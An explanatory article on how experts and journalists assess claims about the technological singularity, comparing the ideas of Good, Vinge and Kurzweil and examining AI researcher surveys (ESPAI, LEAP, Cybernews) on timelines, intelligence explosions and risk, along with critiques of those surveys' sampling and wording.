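# How experts and technology journalists assess claims about the technological singularity

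## What is being claimed when someone speaks of a singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed future point beyond which machine-driven progress is too fast for people to predict or control. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) drives this progress. Machines become better than people at designing machines, and each generation then builds the next. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as density does in theory at the centre of a black hole.

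The idea is older than the AI industry. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists a 1951 text in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities soon after their arrival and at some stage to take control. The versions that still circulate go back to three later works: *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), *The Coming Technological Singularity* by the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), and *The Singularity Is Near* by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005). The three writers made different claims, so anyone judging a statement about "the singularity" first has to find out which one the speaker is making.

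### Three original statements

Good argued in four steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

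I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge included this condition when he quoted the passage, but Kurzweil ended his quotation just before it, which makes Good's claim read as unconditional.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "could design even better machines" to an explosion. A machine's ability to design a better one doesn't establish how much better the new machine would be, how soon it would arrive or at what cost. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on AI risk, used an analogy with nuclear fission to argue that an explosion requires each improvement in intelligence to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is k, a single improvement leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ and so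 on. If k is 0.5, the total never passes 2, and if k is 0.9, it never passes 10, because the gains shrink each round. If k is above 1, the total keeps growing until some physical limit stops it. Good's four steps don't determine the value of k, so they don't justify his "unquestionably".

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing but doesn't affect the four steps of his argument, because they don't depend on the forecast.

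Vinge, writing for a NASA-sponsored symposium, adopted the idea of the runaway process and was more specific about how it might start. He named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He based his timing mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Because AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to that window, which has about four years left, in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), the notes for a conference talk.

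Vinge's main addition was the claim that people can no more foresee a world run by superhuman minds than animals could have foreseen the human one. He noticed this first among science-fiction writers, who found that careful extrapolation now led to something they could not describe. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary technical progress. Vinge's own singularity required superhuman intelligence. He also described what would happen if it never came. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate the growing complexity of their own work, leaving the world with very powerful machines that never woke up.

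Kurzweil, who had been publishing forecasts about machine intelligence since 1989, defined the singularity as a period, rather than an event, in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He treated self-improving machines as one part of a general law under which all technology accelerates. He estimated that the rate of basic technical innovation doubles every decade and the power of information technology doubles about every year. In this version, people merge with their machines instead of being left behind, and afterwards no distinction remains between the two. The limit on prediction is also weaker, because it applies only to people who decline the enhancement.

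In questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs his calculation. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world would spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. A year's new hardware would therefore perform at least 10²⁶ computations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, when Kurzweil placed the singularity, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's new hardware would perform a billion times his estimate for all human brains.

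AI Impacts could find no clear reason for that threshold. The 2045 date is precise mainly because Kurzweil chose a round number to count up to. If machines equal to the whole of humanity arrive every year from the early 2030s, it is odd that nothing profound happens for another decade or more. The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil accepted that hardware is not enough and expected brain science to supply the software in time, but he gave no comparable calculation for the software.

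### One word, three ideas

Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", but later writers used "singularity" for his idea as well as for Vinge's and Kurzweil's, and readers tend to confuse the three ideas. Yudkowsky complained of this and divided the discussion into three schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil's claim is accelerating change. He argues that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form, the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions. Vinge's claim is the event horizon, the idea that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. In the strong form, that future is wholly unpredictable. Good's claim is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligence creates better intelligence. In the strong form, this becomes a chain reaction because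 k, the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers, is above 1.

The modest claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts the event horizon claim, which holds that the future after that point can't be predicted. The forecast also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because faster minds would not keep to a trend set by human engineers.

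Likewise, evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A century of falling computing costs supports the claim that change is accelerating, but it is little evidence that AI can improve AI. A program that speeds up its own training is some evidence for a feedback loop, but its effects may be predictable. The future can also become hard to predict for reasons unrelated to machine intelligence, such as a war.

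Even "runaway" has more than one meaning. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) defines the singularity as infinite progress in finite time, which requires doublings that keep getting faster. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. Ordinary exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so its value is finite at every date. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) objects that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. Kurzweil conceded that his growth rates stay finite and only look like a rupture to people living through them. A steep exponential curve in an article about the singularity is therefore evidence for something weaker than infinite progress in finite time.

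Amnon Eden, who co-edited a volume of essays for and against the singularity, tried to identify what all careful versions of the idea share. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) lists three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Eden also separated two scenarios that the popular media mix up: AI surpassing people, usually presented as a threat, and people enhancing themselves, usually presented as a promise. Someone can accept some of the three elements without the others. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to treat the change as a break in history.

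### The terms for machine ability

Claims about the singularity usually use a few other terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Experts have no agreed test for AGI, so they can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Surveys of researchers often use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. All three terms describe a level of ability, which AI could reach slowly.

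In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems over repeated rounds. This process would drive an intelligence explosion, and it could begin before AGI because the skill that matters is AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, defines the explosion as AI building more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process sustains itself without people. The interviewees used "singularity", "takeoff" and "recursive improvement" in much the same sense. This suggests that Good's idea has become the usual meaning of these terms among AI researchers, though the interviewers recruited people partly for their interest in the subject.

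The phrase "self-improving AI" covers much less than that definition. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) gives a range of examples in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, within a learning framework that people had designed and that it could not alter. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests each change on programming problems. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some that help train the language model it runs on. Klainerman, a sceptic, sees nothing in these systems close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

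How far the process could go also depends on what AI can improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip design and chip production. AI would probably automate the software loop first. Chip production would come last because new factories take a long time to build.

### Four kinds of claim

Whatever a speaker means by the singularity, a statement about it can make four kinds of claim. Each needs its own evidence, but speakers often combine them. Vinge opens his abstract by predicting that we will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly after. These two sentences give a date and an effect, and they assume that creating such intelligence is possible.

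**One claim is that a singularity is possible.** Good, for example, wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". The evidence is partly conceptual. Klainerman doubts that a system that optimises a goal set by people could invent frameworks as new as calculus or general relativity, and he says those who predict an explosion must explain how it could. The evidence is also partly empirical, and concerns whether each round of AI-assisted research brings larger or smaller gains than the last, and whether experiments and chip supply limit progress. If a singularity doesn't arrive by a predicted date, that is little evidence for or against its being possible.

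**Some forecasters claim that the singularity will come by a certain date.** Vinge, for example, wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." A forecaster should provide a trend, a reason to expect it to continue and a threshold that somebody could recognise. The forecaster's past record matters too. Most of the difficulty lies in defining the threshold. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. Forecasters who give a date for the weak singularity have not given one for the strong singularity, and those who give a date only for AGI have not yet dated either.

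**Some claim that the singularity has begun.** Klainerman quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Others have made similar statements in 2026. This claim should be the easiest to check because it is about the present. The evidence would be AI doing the research that produces its successor, humans doing a shrinking share of that work, and faster progress than before AI took part. Large numbers alone are not enough. In 2005 Kurzweil already wrote that the transition was in its early stages because the curves were nearing their "knee", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no knee; the place where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. *Can Intelligence Explode?* raises a deeper difficulty by asking whether people inside an explosion could feel it at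 all if everything around them sped up equally.

Some claims are about the effects a singularity would have. Vinge wrote, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," and Kurzweil expected people to live as long as they wanted. Such claims can be assessed partly through experiments on current systems and the history of how earlier technologies spread. *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, a Los Angeles Times review of Kurzweil's book, drew on that history to object that changes that look fast on paper reach social life very slowly. Predictions of specific effects are also hard to reconcile with the idea of an event horizon, because if nobody can know what follows a singularity, there is little basis for promising either immortality or extinction. Some of the effects could also happen without a singularity. Widespread job losses, for example, would require only capable machines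 and employers willing to use them.

### Who does the assessing

Few readers can test these claims themselves, so they rely on other people's judgment. AI researchers know the systems firsthand, but some work for companies that profit from high expectations. Forecasters estimate how likely an event is by a given date, and the best have a measured record of accuracy. Reporters decide whom to quote and whether to challenge a claim, and editors choose which claims become a headline or a special issue. Vinge noted in 2010 that journalists kept asking him whether the singularity was just a "Rapture of the Nerds". Officials must decide whether a claim justifies a law or a budget, often before the researchers agree.

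## What do AI researchers say when they are surveyed?

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Most of the questions are about dates and risks, but one presents the argument for an intelligence explosion and asks respondents whether they believe it.

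### The explosion question

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of the question. Respondents read a short argument, attributed to "some people", that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents then chose one of five answers to show how likely they thought the argument was to be "broadly correct". A table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full distribution of answers for the first wave, in which 232 people answered this question.

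| How likely is the argument to be broadly correct? | Share of respondents, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

In 2016, 29% leaned towards the argument and 50% leaned against it. Opinion had moved slightly in its favour by 2022, when 54% rated its chance of being correct as "about even" or higher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that a majority did so in 2023 too. It also reports a majority for 2016, but the rounded figures for that year add up to only 50%. The median answer was "about even" in all three surveys. Of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, only 299 answered this question, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by giving each participant a random selection of questions.

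A tenfold speed-up would fit a year's progress into about five weeks. That would count as an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, but it falls far short of infinite progress in finite time. The question is also conditional, so a respondent can call the argument quite likely and still believe that AI will never do nearly all research.

### What would follow human-level AI

Survey respondents also estimate the chances of two outcomes within two years and within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when machines outdo human workers at every task. The first is that machine intelligence dramatically speeds up global technological progress, for example by a factor of ten. The second is that machines are "vastly better than humans at all professions", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Grace and colleagues list the median answers from three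 survey waves side by side.

| Median probability, assuming HLMI exists | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Machines vastly better at all professions within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

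The 80% figure is weaker support for an explosion than it looks, because it covers thirty years. If the pace of progress rose by 8% a year, it would be ten times higher after thirty years, and few people would call that an explosion. A tenfold rise within two years would require the pace to more than triple each year, and the median respondent gave such a rise a one-in-five chance. The table supports Grace and colleagues' conclusion that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but thought it had a substantial chance.

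The two-year figure may understate how many researchers expect an intelligence explosion at some point. HLMI covers every task, including AI research. If machines take over AI research some years before they can do everything else, much of the acceleration could come before HLMI. A respondent who expects this could reasonably give a low figure for the two years after HLMI.

These medians barely changed between 2016 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the same years, respondents brought their expected date for HLMI forward by more than a decade. Perhaps they thought that evidence about when HLMI will arrive has little bearing on what would happen next. They may also have had no firm view and chosen round numbers.

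### Would AI researchers be enough?

Other answers in the same surveys are relevant to how the feedback loop would work. In 2016, AI Impacts asked respondents how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much researcher effort. The median answer was 30% less. For a scenario in which computing costs had fallen only about half as far (on a logarithmic scale), the median answer was 50% less. In 2023, respondents again thought that a slower fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it least.

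This matters because AI that does research adds researcher effort but doesn't directly add computing power. If the pace of progress varies as a power of effort, and half the effort gives 70% of the progress, then progress ten times as fast would take almost ninety times the effort. Software that runs in very many copies might supply that much, so the answers don't rule out an intelligence explosion, but they suggest that respondents saw a limit on how far extra effort alone would go. The calculation is only illustrative, since respondents were thinking about halving an input, not multiplying it by ninety. Grace and colleagues also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered 0% or 100%.

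AI Impacts reports that in 2016 the median respondent expected an even chance of automating truck drivers within 10 years, surgeons within 30 and AI researchers within 50. The median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was only 40 years, which is inconsistent because HLMI by definition includes the work of AI researchers.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automatable. The most common answers fell under computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77). The researchers often chose jobs close to their own. They may know better than anyone how hard this work is, or they may find it easier to see the difficulties in a job they do every day. If they are right, the self-improvement loop would start late, since it depends on machines doing this kind of work.

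In 2023, respondents gave earlier dates for individual tasks. They saw at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028. They gave AI an even chance of being able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and to research and write one within 19 years, by about 2042.

ESPAI provides less evidence about the ideas of Kurzweil and Vinge. Its closest question on accelerating change is whether progress in the respondent's own area was faster in the first or second half of their time there. In 2016, 65% chose the second half and 11% the first. That fits Kurzweil's modest claim, but it covers AI alone, and the median respondent in the 2023 wave had worked in their area for only five years. The closest evidence on Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee a world run by superhuman minds is about the behaviour of particular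 systems. In 2023, 69% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would often surprise people. This is weak support, because a machine can be surprising without making the course of history unpredictable.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

To estimate when machines will reach a milestone, AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of numbers, each a year and the probability that machines will have reached the milestone by then. It fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which many respondents would not have chosen themselves.

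For HLMI, that date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey (which AI Impacts later recalculated as 2060), and 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that survey, gives the date as 2042. The expected wait fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 years in the 2024 survey.

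Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues widened the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but found that this made no notable difference to the opinions reported. The timing suggests that the new language models caused the change, although the survey can't prove it.

AI Impacts asks other respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents nevertheless gave much later dates: 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The gap between the two milestones has narrowed from over a century to 56 years, and AI Impacts can't fully explain it. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the year researchers expect machines to match people should therefore also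 mention 2098.

Individual forecasts vary widely around each average. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a summary of the second wave, shows the individual curves and reports that almost every combination of date and probability has at least one supporter. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest did. Respondents seem to underestimate this disagreement. When AI Impacts asked some of them in 2023 how far they differed from the typical AI researcher on the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

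### An earlier survey and two recent ones

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey that 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI less strictly than AI Impacts later did, as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

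Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions after reaching human level. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The two-year figure matches ESPAI's, and the thirty-year figure is somewhat higher than ESPAI's 50–60%, perhaps because ESPAI's question covers all professions. Different groups of respondents, surveyed over more than a decade, have agreed that a quick jump to superintelligence is possible but unlikely.

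When AI Impacts first ran ESPAI in 2016, respondents predicted later dates than those in previous surveys had, even though AI had advanced in the meantime. AI Impacts thought its stricter definition was part of the reason. The 2042 date from the latest wave is once again close to what Müller and Bostrom's respondents predicted, but for a more demanding milestone.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers a broader group. It regularly surveys the same AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the survey held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI in this survey, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median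 expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These dates are further from ESPAI's 2042 than they appear because they assume that AGI will arrive. The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and even odds that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, which works out to a chance of about 40% by 2050. Their unconditional even-odds date must therefore be later than 2050. They answered more than a year after the last ESPAI respondents and had newer systems to judge by. LEAP's definition also leaves out physical work, which should make its milestone easier to reach. Some of the difference may arise because many of the panel's members don't build AI. Portfolio notes that the median LEAP expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading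 AI labs do.

In a small poll from 1 to 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews found far shorter timelines among 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the results, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The middle respondent expected AGI by about 2031, a decade before the ESPAI date. Cybernews required only that AGI match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some outside its original training. Today's best models come much closer to that than to the ESPAI standard of doing every task better and more cheaply than any worker.

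Cybernews also asked whether recursive self-improvement has begun, which none of the other surveys covered. It described this as a system contributing to a more capable version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Of the respondents, 26.2% said this capability already exists, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never come.

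The 26.2% amounts to 27 people, and they agreed to a fairly modest claim. Under the definition, a system can "contribute" to its successor by writing code that engineers check. The definition also doesn't specify a speed, so a respondent could accept it and still think that each round brings smaller gains than the last. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence already exists. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the same poll, adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence would take a technological breakthrough, and 52.4% thought the same of AGI. Most of these researchers therefore did not expect current methods alone to lead to superintelligence, even if some thought that AI was already improving AI.

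| Survey | When asked | Who answered | What has to happen | When respondents expect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 experts | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | Even chance by 2040–2050 |
| ESPAI, first wave | 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Even chance by 2061 |
| ESPAI, second wave | 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Same | Even chance by 2059 (later 2060) |
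| ESPAI, third wave | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Same | Even chance by 2047 |
| ESPAI, fourth wave | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Same | Even chance by 2042 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Panel of experts and superforecasters | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Middle answer three to five years away |

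The three definitions of human-level AI in use since 2024 explain at least some of the gap between 2031 and 2050. The samples also differ. For the fourth ESPAI wave, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at frontier labs are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it draws its list from.

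### What they expect it to do to people

Most researchers who answer these surveys are hopeful about advanced AI but also see a real chance of disaster. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, while 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

AI Impacts also asks more directly for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when the average was 18.3%. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more, which pulls the average above the median. A high estimate doesn't require belief in an intelligence explosion, because someone could expect AI to advance slowly and still fear that people will gradually hand over control.

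Cybernews asked how plausible it was that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. 30.4% answered "very plausible" and another 33.3% "somewhat plausible", though a person may call an event plausible while giving it only a 5% chance. When the same people chose the greatest danger of the next ten years, the largest group (37.9%) picked malicious use by humans.

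For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, in what they believe is the largest such survey so far. When respondents could describe their main worry in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. This doesn't contradict the ESPAI figures, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance when asked for a number and still worry more from day to day about fraud or false information.

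Researchers also disagree about how to respond to the risks. When AI Impacts asked in the 2024 ESPAI wave which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. The two results don't measure a trend, because Cybernews asked what developers should do rather than what would make respondents optimistic. Opinion may still have shifted in the two years between them, which ended with a series of public warnings from inside the labs.

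### The numbers taken at face value

The 2023 ESPAI answers allow a rough estimate of the probability of a singularity by a given year, which no survey here measured directly. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. If it arrived, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of dramatically faster progress within two years and an 80% chance within thirty. Multiplying these figures gives a 10% chance of such a speed-up by 2049 and a 40% chance by 2077. Both are closer to minimums than to best estimates, because HLMI could arrive a little after 2047 and still leave time for the speed-up, or the speed-up could come before HLMI.

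The method is crude because it combines an average with medians from different groups of people and assumes that the date of HLMI has no effect on what follows. Using the 2042 date from the 2024 wave, with the other answers unchanged, would make each resulting date five years earlier.

The same method can test Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans would follow within two years. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 1% for such machines by 2029.

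## How far can these surveys be trusted?

Those calculations take the survey answers at face value. Errors can enter when organisers choose whom to invite, invitees decide whether to reply, respondents read the questions, analysts combine the answers and journalists report them. Critics have complained about each of these steps. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves of ESPAI, answers many of the complaints in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025).

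### The nine in ten who did not answer

Only about 10% of invited researchers replied to the fourth wave of the AI Impacts survey in December 2024. If the other 90% would have answered differently, the published percentages are wrong. Nobody can measure this non-response bias directly without the missing answers, but simple arithmetic shows how large it could be.

Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A tenth of the people invited responded, so their answers account for 5.1 percentage points of the figure for everyone invited. The rest of that figure is nine-tenths of the unknown percentage of non-respondents who would give the same answer.

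| Share of non-respondents who would also say "at least 10%" | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 41% | 42% |
| 51% (same as respondents) | 51% |
| 61% | 60% |
| 100% | 95% |

Without any assumption about the non-respondents, the survey shows only that the true share is between 5% and 95%. The extremes are far-fetched. The true share would be below 25% only if fewer than about 22% of the non-respondents saw a risk of that size, which is less than half the proportion among respondents. A gap that wide is possible if opinions about AI risk determined who replied, but unlikely if most non-respondents were just busy.

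Grace argues that people's opinions had little effect on whether they responded. Most of her evidence comes from the 2023 wave, when 15% replied. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which suggests that the questions about extinction did not drive many sceptics away. Grace also examined respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part to raise an alarm, and their median estimate of the extinction risk was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

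Her team also looked up personal details of many non-respondents. Women replied at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. But only about one in ten of those invited were women, so even if their answers differed from men's by 30 percentage points, their lower response rate would shift an overall percentage by about one point. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often than average. They expected human-level AI sooner and saw more risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecasts earlier and the estimated risk higher.

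These checks make it unlikely that the 5% median is due to worried researchers responding in disproportionate numbers. They are weaker evidence about researchers who delete the email because they think the survey is worthless. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Twelve did, and two of them included objections to the likely consequences of such research in their reasons. Grace took this as a hint that opinion might explain about a tenth of refusals, though she doubted it was that many. If opinion did explain a tenth, and all of those people would have put the risk below 10%, the 51% would fall to about 46%.

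Grace also defends the response rate as normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a normal rate doesn't make a sample representative. There is more reason for caution about the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4% according to Grace. Only 3% of its respondents named existential risk as their main worry.

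The 2024 sample probably under-represents staff at frontier labs. Even if they should have been a tenth of the sample and were missing altogether, and their answers differed from everyone else's by 30 percentage points, including them would change a result by only three points. But they can see systems that the public can't, and a survey that counts everyone's answers equally can't take this into account.

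### Who counts as an expert

ESPAI's organizers invite every author they can reach from six leading AI publication venues. Soon after AI Impacts published the 2023 results, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the six venues don't include FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. People who study the present harms of AI, such as discrimination, might well answer questions about extinction differently.

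Grace defends the list by arguing that a fixed set of venues is more transparent than hand-picking experts. AI Impacts found similar opinions when it expanded from two venues to six. However, the four new venues also publish mainly technical work, so this is little evidence of how ethics researchers would have answered. *FAQ* doesn't address their absence.

Mitchell had ignored her invitation because she rarely answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the people who do reply are more junior or more eager to be heard. Payment could further increase the share of junior respondents. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter argued that if people take part for the money, their views have less effect on whether they reply, but academics and junior employees become more likely to reply.

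Other organisers define expertise differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, required at least two years of work on AI risk or three substantial publications. This requirement selects people who have thought about the dangers, but perhaps also people who chose the field because the dangers worried them. Only 4% of those who named their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company. ESPAI has the opposite weakness, because many of its respondents build AI but have barely considered its effects on society. Grace and colleagues accept that the respondents are experts in AI research who may have no particular skill at forecasting.

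Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outdo people at every task. That objection is fair for the questions about what would follow human-level AI, but not for the general form of the question behind the 51%, which is about "future AI advances" and doesn't include that assumption. Grace says that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, including misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction.

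Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invites speculation about extinction without describing how extinction would happen. One of the three versions of the extinction question names a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, but doesn't explain how that would lead to disaster. Respondents have to imagine the scenario themselves, so two people who both answer 5% may be thinking of different events.

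Critics also pointed to the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please anyone. She also thinks it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias by paying respondents and then introduce bias for the funders' sake. Outsiders can look for bias without knowing the organisers' motives, by reading the survey questions and reanalysing the 2023 data with open-source code that AI Impacts has released.

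Dietterich's broadest objection was that most respondents don't do a careful analysis before answering. Grace largely concedes this and describes the answers as rough guesses. She thinks they are still useful because they disprove the claim that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. That is a good defence of ESPAI as a measure of what researchers believe, but it gives little reason to rely on the dates they predict.

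### Two questions that should have one answer

Respondents in the 2024 wave gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of the full automation of labor by 2098. The HLMI question covers every task and the labor question covers every occupation. Since jobs are made up of tasks, the two dates should be almost the same.

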